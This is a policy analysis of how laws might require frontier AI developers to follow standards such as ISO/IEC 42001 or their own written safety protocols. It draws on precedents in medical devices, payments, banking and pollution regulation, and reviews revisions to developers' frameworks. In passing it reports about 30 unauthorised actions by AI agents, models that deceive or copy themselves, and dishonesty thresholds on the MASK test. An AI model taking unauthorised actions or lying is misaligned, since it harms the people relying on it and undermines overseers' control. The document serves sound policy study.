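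The fast drafting of EU AI standards has made the process harder for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open.

### Who may read a harmonised standard?

European standards normally cost money, as ISO's do. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused on the grounds that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

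The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that decision on 5 March 2024. It had already held in 2016, in *James Elliott*, a case about building materials, that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Many companies have little real choice but to follow a standard, even if they are free in theory to ignore it, because the presumption of conformity is such an advantage. The judges reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires, and that consumers may want to check whether a product complies. They found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the refusal.

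The ruling was about access to documents held by the Commission. It did not abolish copyright in standards or decide whether the four texts were eligible for it. Standards bodies can still sell their texts, and a person who obtains a free copy does not automatically have the right to republish it. By contrast, the US appeals court in the *ASTM* case allowed a non-profit to post standards but did not give anyone a right to demand them from the government.

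The Court's reasoning should apply to EN 18286 now that the Commission has listed it. It would not apply to ISO/IEC 42001 as long as that standard remains a commercial text with no role in EU law. If the Commission listed a European version, ISO might have to share it for free, which may make ISO less willing to have its standards used this way.

### China's working test for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The measures forbid various kinds of content, but they don't specify how much testing is enough.

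TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft of its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in October 2023 and the final text at the end of February 2024. A company tests its service against the document, or hires someone else to do so, and submits the results when it applies to register.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF, the TC260 document contains pass marks:

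- The company must not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or harmful.
- It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making a model that refuses everything.

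An inspector can check each of these figures, but a pass rate suits some risks better than others. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, which may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, breaches of other people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It mentions malware, biological weapons and models that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no test for them. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control at more length, but it is guidance.

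The *Basic Security Requirements* started as a technical document, which ranks below a national standard and has no legal force of its own. The CAC's approval process gave it practical force, because a company that ignored it was unlikely to be able to register. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. The government then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means "recommended", so the standard is still formally voluntary.

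China has also made one AI standard compulsory. GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, specifies how companies must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Labelling suits a mandatory standard much better than catastrophic risk does, because an inspector can check whether a label is present.

TC260 produced its final text about six months after the Interim Measures took effect. It could work quickly partly because it wrote for one kind of service and one regulator. The CAC guides the committee, so the body that approves services also strongly influences the test. Chinese AI companies help with the drafting and can argue for practical thresholds, but they are poorly placed to resist political requirements from the authority that decides whether they can launch. In Europe, the Commission requests a standard and checks the result, while its representatives observe the committee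 without drafting. That separation makes it harder for the Commission to insert a political demand, but it also means that the Commission cannot order the committee to finish.

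## What happened when other fields required a standard or a written plan?

Regulators of medical devices, card payments and banks had to choose between requiring a published standard and requiring a written plan years before anyone drafted a frontier AI law. Some made a standard binding, and it has worked as law. The best evidence on whether either approach reduces harm comes from studies of toxic chemicals and workplace injuries. Required plans and certified management systems both seem to have helped somewhat, but the firms that seek certificates are often better run to begin with.

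### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules since 1978 on how medical device makers run their factories. In February 2026 it replaced most of them with ISO 13485, the international management standard for medical devices, according to AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) requires a manufacturer to document a quality management system "that complies with the applicable requirements of ISO 13485" and specifies the 2016 edition. If the manufacturer fails to comply, federal law treats its devices as adulterated.

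The closest precedent for a law requiring ISO/IEC 42001 is the requirement to follow ISO 13485. Both standards apply to organisations. ISO 13485 covers how a medical device company designs products, chooses suppliers and handles complaints, but doesn't specify how well a pacemaker must work.

The FDA made the change mainly to reduce duplication. Companies that sold devices abroad often had to follow both ISO 13485 and the substantially similar American rules, so they prepared two sets of documents and audited themselves twice. The agency estimated that the change would save industry $532 million a year after costs of about $8 million, with almost all of the savings coming from lighter paperwork, audits and training. The FDA considered its old rules effective and expected the new ones to give the same level of assurance. The case therefore shows that a standard can cheaply replace an equivalent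 rule, but it is not evidence that adopting a standard makes products safer.

The FDA kept some of its own rules alongside the standard. ISO 13485 requires companies to have "defined operations for labelling and packaging" but gives little further detail. Because many device recalls involve labels or packaging, the FDA still requires manufacturers to inspect labels before use. It also kept its rules on device identification, tracing and complaint reporting. Where the standard conflicts with a federal statute, the statute prevails.

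Several companies asked the FDA to accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of an inspection. The FDA refused because it does not supervise ordinary certification bodies or evaluate their reports, and their audits may not cover a company's other federal duties. It does accept some audits under a programme it runs with regulators from four other countries, who approve the auditors and oversee their work. A state that accepted any accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be relying on the kind of certificate the FDA refused.

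The FDA also dealt with two of the legal problems that a frontier law would face. A new edition of ISO 13485 will not be binding until the agency evaluates it and amends the rule, and anyone can read the 2016 edition online for free.

Two differences make the precedent weaker for frontier AI. First, the FDA reviews the riskiest devices before they go on sale, so the management standard is one safeguard among several. None of the state frontier laws gives a regulator that power. Second, ISO 13485 and the FDA's rules had been converging since 1996, partly because FDA staff served on the ISO committee. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such history with frontier law, and it requires only five of the ten matters in the state statutes.

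### Payment cards in Nevada

Nevada went further than the FDA by letting a private body update what the law requires. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) comes from a council that the big card companies founded. Under the Nevada statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, a business that accepts payment cards "shall comply with the current version" of the standard by the date the council sets.

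Nevada's data security law incorporates the PCI standard as it changes. A California court rejected this method, called dynamic incorporation, when Culver City tied its wiring rules to a private code. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009) named the standard's constant changes as one of the law's biggest problems. Minnesota had been more cautious and adopted only part of one subsection of the standard, according to InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009). Justia's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information* (2025) still lists Nevada's clause in the state's code.

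The statute does not state its purpose, but it protects a business that complies from liability for damages after a data breach, unless the breach resulted from the business's gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Most shops' contracts with their banks already required them to comply with PCI DSS, so this protection may have mattered more to them than the statutory duty.

PCI DSS is also very different from ISO/IEC 42001. It addresses one hazard, the theft of card data, with concrete technical rules, such as those on encryption and network security. A frontier AI equivalent would be a detailed standard on, say, protecting model weights. Nevada's experience therefore provides little evidence about the effects of requiring a general management standard like ISO/IEC 42001.

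### Bank cybersecurity in New York

New York's Department of Financial Services, which also houses the office that will implement the RAISE Act, chose to require a written plan for cybersecurity. Its rule, 23 NYCRR 500, took effect on 1 March 2017 and was phased in over two years, according to Vullo's *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2018), a memo from the department's superintendent to the firms it regulates. Each bank, insurer or other licensed firm must assess its own risks and run a cybersecurity programme that includes the elements listed in the rule, among them a policy and controls on who can access its systems. The firm must base its written policies on that assessment and have a senior officer or the board approve them, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *New York Is Raising the Cybersecurity Bar* (2017). The firm must also certify its compliance to the department every year.

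According to the rule's opening section, the department made this choice because it wanted minimum standards flexible enough for programmes to match each firm's risks and keep up with technology. In 2021 it added that it "does not require a specific standard or framework" for the risk assessment, as the law firm Orrick (2021) reported. It does expect firms to use one that suits them, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This expectation goes further than the frontier laws of California and Illinois, under which a developer could probably explain why it uses no outside standard.

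Firms still complained that several provisions of the draft were overly prescriptive or had too little to do with the risk assessment, according to the New York Department of Financial Services' *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*. Some feared they would have to hire a full-time chief information security officer. The department replied that a qualified person must do the job but could have another title and other duties.

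An amendment to the rule that took effect on 1 November 2023 added requirements for larger firms, which the rule calls Class A companies, according to Cullen and Dykman's *New York State Cybersecurity Regulation Expanded to Include New Requirements* (2023). The New York Department of Financial Services' *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024) notes that the original rule had meanwhile become a model for federal and state regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission. A rule that requires a written plan can evidently become more specific as the regulator learns, without naming a standard.

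The department can also send examiners. In 2020 they found that a mortgage lender, Residential Mortgage Services, had never reported a breach and had no adequate risk assessment. The company had nevertheless certified in its yearly filing that it complied, and the department learned of the problems only when examiners checked. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million.

### A legal defence in Ohio

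Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business has a defence to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, it must write, maintain and comply with a cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The listed frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. Ohio does not require businesses to have a cybersecurity programme.

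Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* reports that the legislature's stated aim was better security "through voluntary action". The law therefore ties a programme's proper scale to the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and the resources it has. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University, points out that this lets a firm tailor its programme.

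Ohio handled new editions better than Colorado's repealed AI Act did, by giving businesses a year to conform when a framework changes. Unlike the broader frameworks, PCI DSS is not enough on its own, and a firm that relies on it must also conform to another framework on the list.

The law firm Vorys warns that a business may struggle to prove that it conforms to a listed framework, because many of them have no standard certification process. A defence based on the NIST AI RMF would have the same problem.

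| | What binds the firm | New editions | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | ISO 13485:2016 plus the agency's own additions | Only after the agency amends its rule | FDA inspections, or audits that regulators oversee |
| Nevada, payment cards | The whole of PCI DSS | Automatic, by the council's deadline | None specified in the section |
| New York, financial firms | The firm's own programme, with listed elements | Not applicable | Yearly certification and state examinations |
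| Ohio, personal data | Nothing, but conformity gives a defence | One year to adapt | A court, if someone sues |

### Do required plans reduce harm?

The most useful study of required plans concerns toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required factories to study their use of these chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but didn't order any particular reduction. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in states with and without these laws. Plants under a planning law cut their total releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. The additional reduction was roughly 30 per cent and lasted about six years after a state adopted its law.

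The design avoids the most obvious source of bias because the plants didn't volunteer. Well-run and careless plants in the same state were under the same law. But the states chose to pass the laws, and a state that did so may also have been pressing its plants in other ways.

The effect may have faded because factories found the cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping an unneeded solvent, when they wrote their first plan, and had fewer left to find later. That would still be a success, but it suggests that a law requiring only a plan won't produce steady progress.

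The pollution figures also came from the factories. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* summarises related work on Massachusetts, where a plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a set amount. A plant whose use fell just below the threshold disappeared from the data, as if its pollution had stopped. This effect may account for up to 40 per cent of the state's apparent decline in releases. Rankings that sorted plants into quarters by their reported pollution could be wrong 45 per cent of the time.

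Another study besides Bennear's found an effect. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes and in what the programmes contained, and found strong evidence that the programmes can affect releases.

Food safety provides some further support. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the FDA made juice producers write and follow hazard plans. But they warn that without continued oversight, firms may "go through the motions" when they write their plans.

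### Do certificates show anything?

Firms usually choose whether to seek certification, which makes its effect much harder to measure. If certified factories have fewer accidents, the standard may have made them safer, or factories that were already safe may have found the audit easy to pass.

Potoski and Prakash addressed this problem in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), a study of more than 3,700 US facilities and ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They first modelled which facilities were likely to seek certification, using characteristics such as past compliance, and then took that model into account when estimating the effect of certification. Certified facilities spent about 7 per cent less time in violation of air pollution law. The estimate could still be wrong if the model missed a trait that leads managers both to seek certification and to obey the law,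 such as conscientiousness, which no database records.

Potoski and Prakash thought the standard worked because firms that joined were rewarded with a good reputation among outsiders. If so, compulsory certification might achieve less. A firm can't stand out by holding a certificate that all its competitors must hold too, and the last firms to join would be those least interested in what the standard says.

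*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so even a small effect is mildly encouraging.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard, using certification records and federal injury data. They separated the two explanations and found evidence for both. Safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent. Buyers who treat the certificate as a sign of a safer supplier are therefore probably right. A legislator should count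 only the reduction that followed certification, because a mandate that applies to all firms can't select the safer ones.

Voluntary programmes without certification can look more effective than they are. Under its 33/50 Program in the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third and then by half. Releases fell, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied facilities' participation and emissions from 1991 to 1995 and found that taking part was not associated with the decline.

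Some firms also hold a certificate without changing much. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified industrial organisations in Canada and found much ceremonial compliance, with documents that satisfied the auditors but had little connection to daily work. Nine case studies can't show how common this is, but a researcher inside a plant can observe what people do instead of inferring it from the certificate, as in the statistical studies.

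*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed 172 Chinese firms with ISO 9000 quality certificates. How thoroughly the firms followed the standard depended on whether their customers cared whether they did, monitored them and would punish failures. Because every firm had a certificate, the results can't reflect differences between firms that sought one and firms that didn't. But the firms reported on their own practice, and some may have overstated how well they followed the standard.

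### What inspections add

Government inspections have produced comparable gains. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that US plants reduced their air emissions by 15 per cent on average after a Clean Air Act inspection. Agencies don't inspect plants at random, so part of that reduction might have happened anyway.

California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random, which created something close to an experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell by 26 per cent.

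How auditors are paid also affects what they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification also choose and pay their auditors, although those auditors check management records rather than measure pollution.

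### What carries over to frontier AI

None of these studies could be repeated for frontier AI. Bennear's study covered 31,000 plants, many of them in states without a planning law. SaferAI found only twelve developers with published protocols to score in 2025, and the largest of them will soon be subject to all three state laws, which leaves no comparison group.

A law's effect on outcomes is harder to measure. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 per cent a year and a law cut it to 0.5 per cent, which would be a great success. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law had worked, though both supporters and critics could cite them as proof.

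Near-misses are more common, so a regulator could count those instead. Four companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents in about four months of 2026. But this count would share a weakness with the Massachusetts pollution data, because developers decide what counts as an incident and which incidents to report. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A rise in reported AI incidents might reflect more dangerous models or more honest reporting.

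Chemical accidents are a better comparison for the AI harms at issue than routine pollution is, because they too are rare and severe. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, discuss two attempts to prevent such accidents by changing how plants are run: a section of the federal Clean Air Act and a trade association programme called Responsible Care. Responsible Care has managers assess accident risks, train staff and write an emergency plan, but prescribes no technology or level of safety. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its members improved more slowly than other chemical firms, but they measured improvement by toxic emissions because major accidents were too infrequent to compare.

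A drop in common harms also doesn't necessarily mean that rare ones are less likely. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving personal injury rate for evidence that its refineries were safe from such disasters. A standard that reduces cuts and falls by 20 per cent might do nothing to prevent explosions. Likewise, ISO/IEC 42001 might make a developer's chatbot more reliable without making its next model any less useful to someone planning a biological attack.

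Standards in particular have trouble keeping up with rapid change. The 2016 edition of ISO 13485 became binding in the United States ten years after publication, and the last two years were a transition period that manufacturers had asked for. That delay is tolerable for syringes, but if the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold during the transition alone. Developers can change written protocols faster, but they can also change them to suit a model they already want to release.

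Another difference is that precautions in these other fields can save a company money, which weakens the case for both approaches. A factory that plans carefully may find that it can buy less solvent, and one that prevents injuries pays less compensation. Some of the benefit in these studies probably came from showing managers savings they had overlooked. The most important safeguards for a frontier model can be expensive, such as a three-month delay while competitors release theirs, and most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. A protocol may bring such a safeguard to the developer's attention, but it gives the developer no financial reason to adopt it.

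Stavins and Miller list four conditions under which requiring firms to plan is likely to be more cost-effective than other regulation: the firms differ greatly, the risk is hard to measure, ordinary rules would need more information than the regulator has, and the size of the risk is uncertain. Frontier AI meets the last three conditions but fits the first poorly, because its few large developers build similar products.

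Close inspection of frontier AI developers is affordable because there are few of them. The FDA has to cover medical device factories around the world, and New York's financial regulator supervises thousands of firms. An inspector could check a dozen developers against either the ISO standard or a written protocol, provided the state could hire people who understand the models.

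## What have the written-protocol laws produced, and who checks it?

Developers have published fuller documents on catastrophic risk since California passed its law, but nobody has the job of regularly checking whether they follow them. All the evidence so far comes from California, because the framework duties in New York and Illinois had not begun by early December 2026. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

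### What developers wrote about standards

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address ten matters, including the incorporation of standards. OpenAI and xAI each covered standards in a few lines.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" national and international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF, but does not claim to conform to either. On information security it goes further, claiming ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

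xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, says that the company "references standards such as" the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, evaluates them in annual reviews, and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards. What this integration involves is hard to tell, since neither the NIST AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 contains a benchmark. In the previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the same sentence also cited practices from the Frontier Model Forum, such as red-teaming protocols. xAI removed those references, which were the closest to frontier risk.

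*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, says Google does not appear to have written a separate document for the law. The company updated its existing protocol, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April. The protocol's description of how Google manages risk cites neither NIST nor ISO. A footnote cites other developers' protocols, METR's work and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports. For security, Google starts from a level defined by RAND, an American research institute, and adds measures against insiders and well-funded attackers. All of these could plausibly count as "industry-consensus best practices".

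Anthropic makes the firmest claim of the four. It reported that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. California could not easily enforce that claim, because Anthropic made it in a separate announcement and named no standards when it announced its SB 53 framework.

| Developer | Standards or practices named | What it claims | Could an outsider test the claim? |
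|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 27001 and related security standards | "Informed by" the AI standards; certified to ISO/IEC 27001 | Only the certificate |
| xAI | NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 | Refers to them, reviews them yearly and integrates them into benchmarks and safeguards | Hardly; the state could ask for records of the reviews |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers' protocols, Frontier Model Forum reports, a RAND security level | Draws on them; adopts the RAND level as a baseline | Partly; an inspector could look for the security measures |
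| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001, in a separate announcement | Certified by an accredited body | Yes, by checking the certificate and its scope |

This is roughly what one would expect from the law's incentives. OpenAI and xAI kept their wording on AI standards loose, which gives the state little to enforce. OpenAI was precise about information security, where business customers have long asked for certificates. If Anthropic let its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lapse and said so, it would probably not violate SB 53, unless its framework also promised to keep the certificate.

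### What the frameworks commit developers to

The developers' frameworks are more specific about dangerous capabilities than about standards. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST AI RMF contains a capability threshold this specific.

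OpenAI also promises more than SB 53 requires. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced that risk enough. California could enforce this promise because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework. But the state would have trouble proving a breach, because OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and it "may" ask outside experts for their views but doesn't have to.

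Google DeepMind can relax its commitments in other ways. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, its weights need either the recommended level of security or another level that Google considers adequate. Google might consider a level adequate because competitors protect similar models no better. When it judges whether a release is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. It may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards, which gives up one of the main advantages of a threshold-based protocol over ISO/IEC 42001.

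Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53, and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. OpenAI likewise uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The duty to comply therefore applies most clearly to the document a company wrote to meet the legal minimum, and the company's more ambitious promises may fall outside that duty.

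The GovAI reviewer thinks this separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one document. The separation has some merit, though, because a company that faced a fine for missing any published target might stop publishing ambitious ones.

### What independent assessors found

The most detailed scores date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline and don't measure the law's effect. Stelling and colleagues gave twelve developers a median score of 18 per cent, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They concluded that the developers' documents might be better seen as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

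The documents had become fuller by July 2026. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also says the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or clarity about who makes decisions. It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits.

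The GovAI reviewer had a similar view of Google's April update. The update was an improvement overall because Google added an earlier set of warning levels and raised its security standard, but the new governance section does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Scores of this kind describe a document at a single point in time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares 12 pairs of successive versions of these documents from seven developers. It records whether each commitment became stronger or weaker, and whether the company disclosed the change in its own changelog or announcement.

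Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where companies published an account of a revision, they did not fully identify 64 per cent of all material changes, including additions. For about half of those, they named the general topic but not what had changed. They did not fully identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

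Most of the texts behind these figures are voluntary policies, not frameworks written for SB 53. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models also disagreed fairly often about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is more robust, since it held whichever developer Zhu left out. But a weaker commitment does not always mean a more dangerous model, because some of the old commitments may have been badly designed.

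The results do not suggest that the law made companies more open about revisions. The accounts left 60 per cent of the changes partly or wholly unidentified in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in five revisions after it, but eight revisions are too few to show much either way.

A small change by Microsoft may matter more for the choice between standards and protocols. The company used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review once a year. A legal minimum can evidently lower a company's commitments as well as raise them, and a mandatory standard could have the same effect on any company that already exceeded it.

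### A law without a minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal AI rules, makes the main criticism of SB 53, which is that the law holds companies to their commitments but does not require those commitments to be any good. A large developer could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A developer that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing an updated policy. Even a developer that discovered a serious catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

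This is largely right as a reading of the statute, but none of the large developers' frameworks discussed here comes close to the do-nothing example. Customers, employees, journalists and European regulators also read these documents, which gives companies reasons to promise something. Those reasons may weaken when a promise becomes expensive to keep.

The group's preferred alternative was New York's 2025 bill, which required reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York has since replaced that text.

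The group also objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. xAI's latest revision shows what an investigator might have to work with. Zhu found 44 material changes between the December 2025 and June 2026 versions, including 24 that weakened the document, and no changelog, announcement or other account of the changes. The earlier version allowed xAI to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That limit was very lenient, but an outsider could have checked whether a model met it. The new version instead has a general statement about acceptable risk and a margin of security.

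If xAI published no justification for these changes, it seems to have broken SB 53's rule on material modifications. But Zhu may have missed a published justification, and the statute does not define "material modification". The attorney general would have to settle both points before bringing a case.

Meta's 2026 revision weakened a promise but was more open about it. Under the old version, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level. Under the new one, it may deploy such a model if strong evidence shows that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta stated this change in its changelog and also added 57 commitments. Whether the new rule is less safe depends on how well the safeguards work, but readers can see what changed and argue about it.

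### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 change to its pause commitments is the best-known test of the criticism, and Zhu reproduces the relevant passages. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic compared models during training with the model that had first required its stricter security standard. If a new model was at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until that standard was in place and sufficient.

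Version 3.0 instead makes a promise that applies only when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also removed a commitment to delete model weights in certain circumstances.

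Anthropic publicly explained that it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do. This argument is serious because if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous models built by worse people. But every company in a race can make the same argument, including those that are not careful.

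Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that SB 53 would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies. Anthropic changed its pause commitment openly, but that commitment was in its voluntary policy, which it distinguishes from its framework under the law. Breaking the old commitment would therefore probably not have counted as failing to comply with that framework. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That ban would cover the voluntary policy, but a company that openly changes its plans has not made a false statement.

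Putting the promise in Anthropic's SB 53 framework would have changed little. The law would have required Anthropic to publish the new text and a justification, and the company published both anyway. California could have fined Anthropic only for training past the limit while the old promise was still in force.

Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but Zhu found that it omitted 27 of the 86 material changes and only partly identified another 31. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to pausing or delaying whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. In 2024 it weakened this to a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and Zhu found no mention of that change in the changelog.

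Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which does fall under SB 53, has changed too. Anthropic published it in December 2025 and had revised it three times by the end of July 2026. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories in March, and in June it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". By the time of Zhu's study, Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from its website, so a reader who had not saved a copy could not tell whether the new thresholds were stricter or looser. The framework sections of the state laws do not require developers to keep old versions available.

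ISO/IEC 42001 would not have prevented any of these changes, since it also lets a company revise its own risk criteria. Its document-control rules would have let a certification auditor, but not the public, see the old versions.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

Defenders of SB 53 reply that it was never meant to be the final set of rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, argues that regulating AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose it so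 that legislators can write better rules later.

*Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, warns that early implementation choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how the state sorts incident reports, will shape California's approach for years. It recommends that the state build up the organisations that can evaluate models, make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor helped to lead the state report that inspired SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

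The argument already has some support. Zhu could measure how often companies weaken their commitments only because companies publish them. The study also led to a proposal that developers be required to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, which a legislature could adopt in one sentence. If California had required ISO/IEC 42001 instead, most of the evidence would be in confidential audit files.

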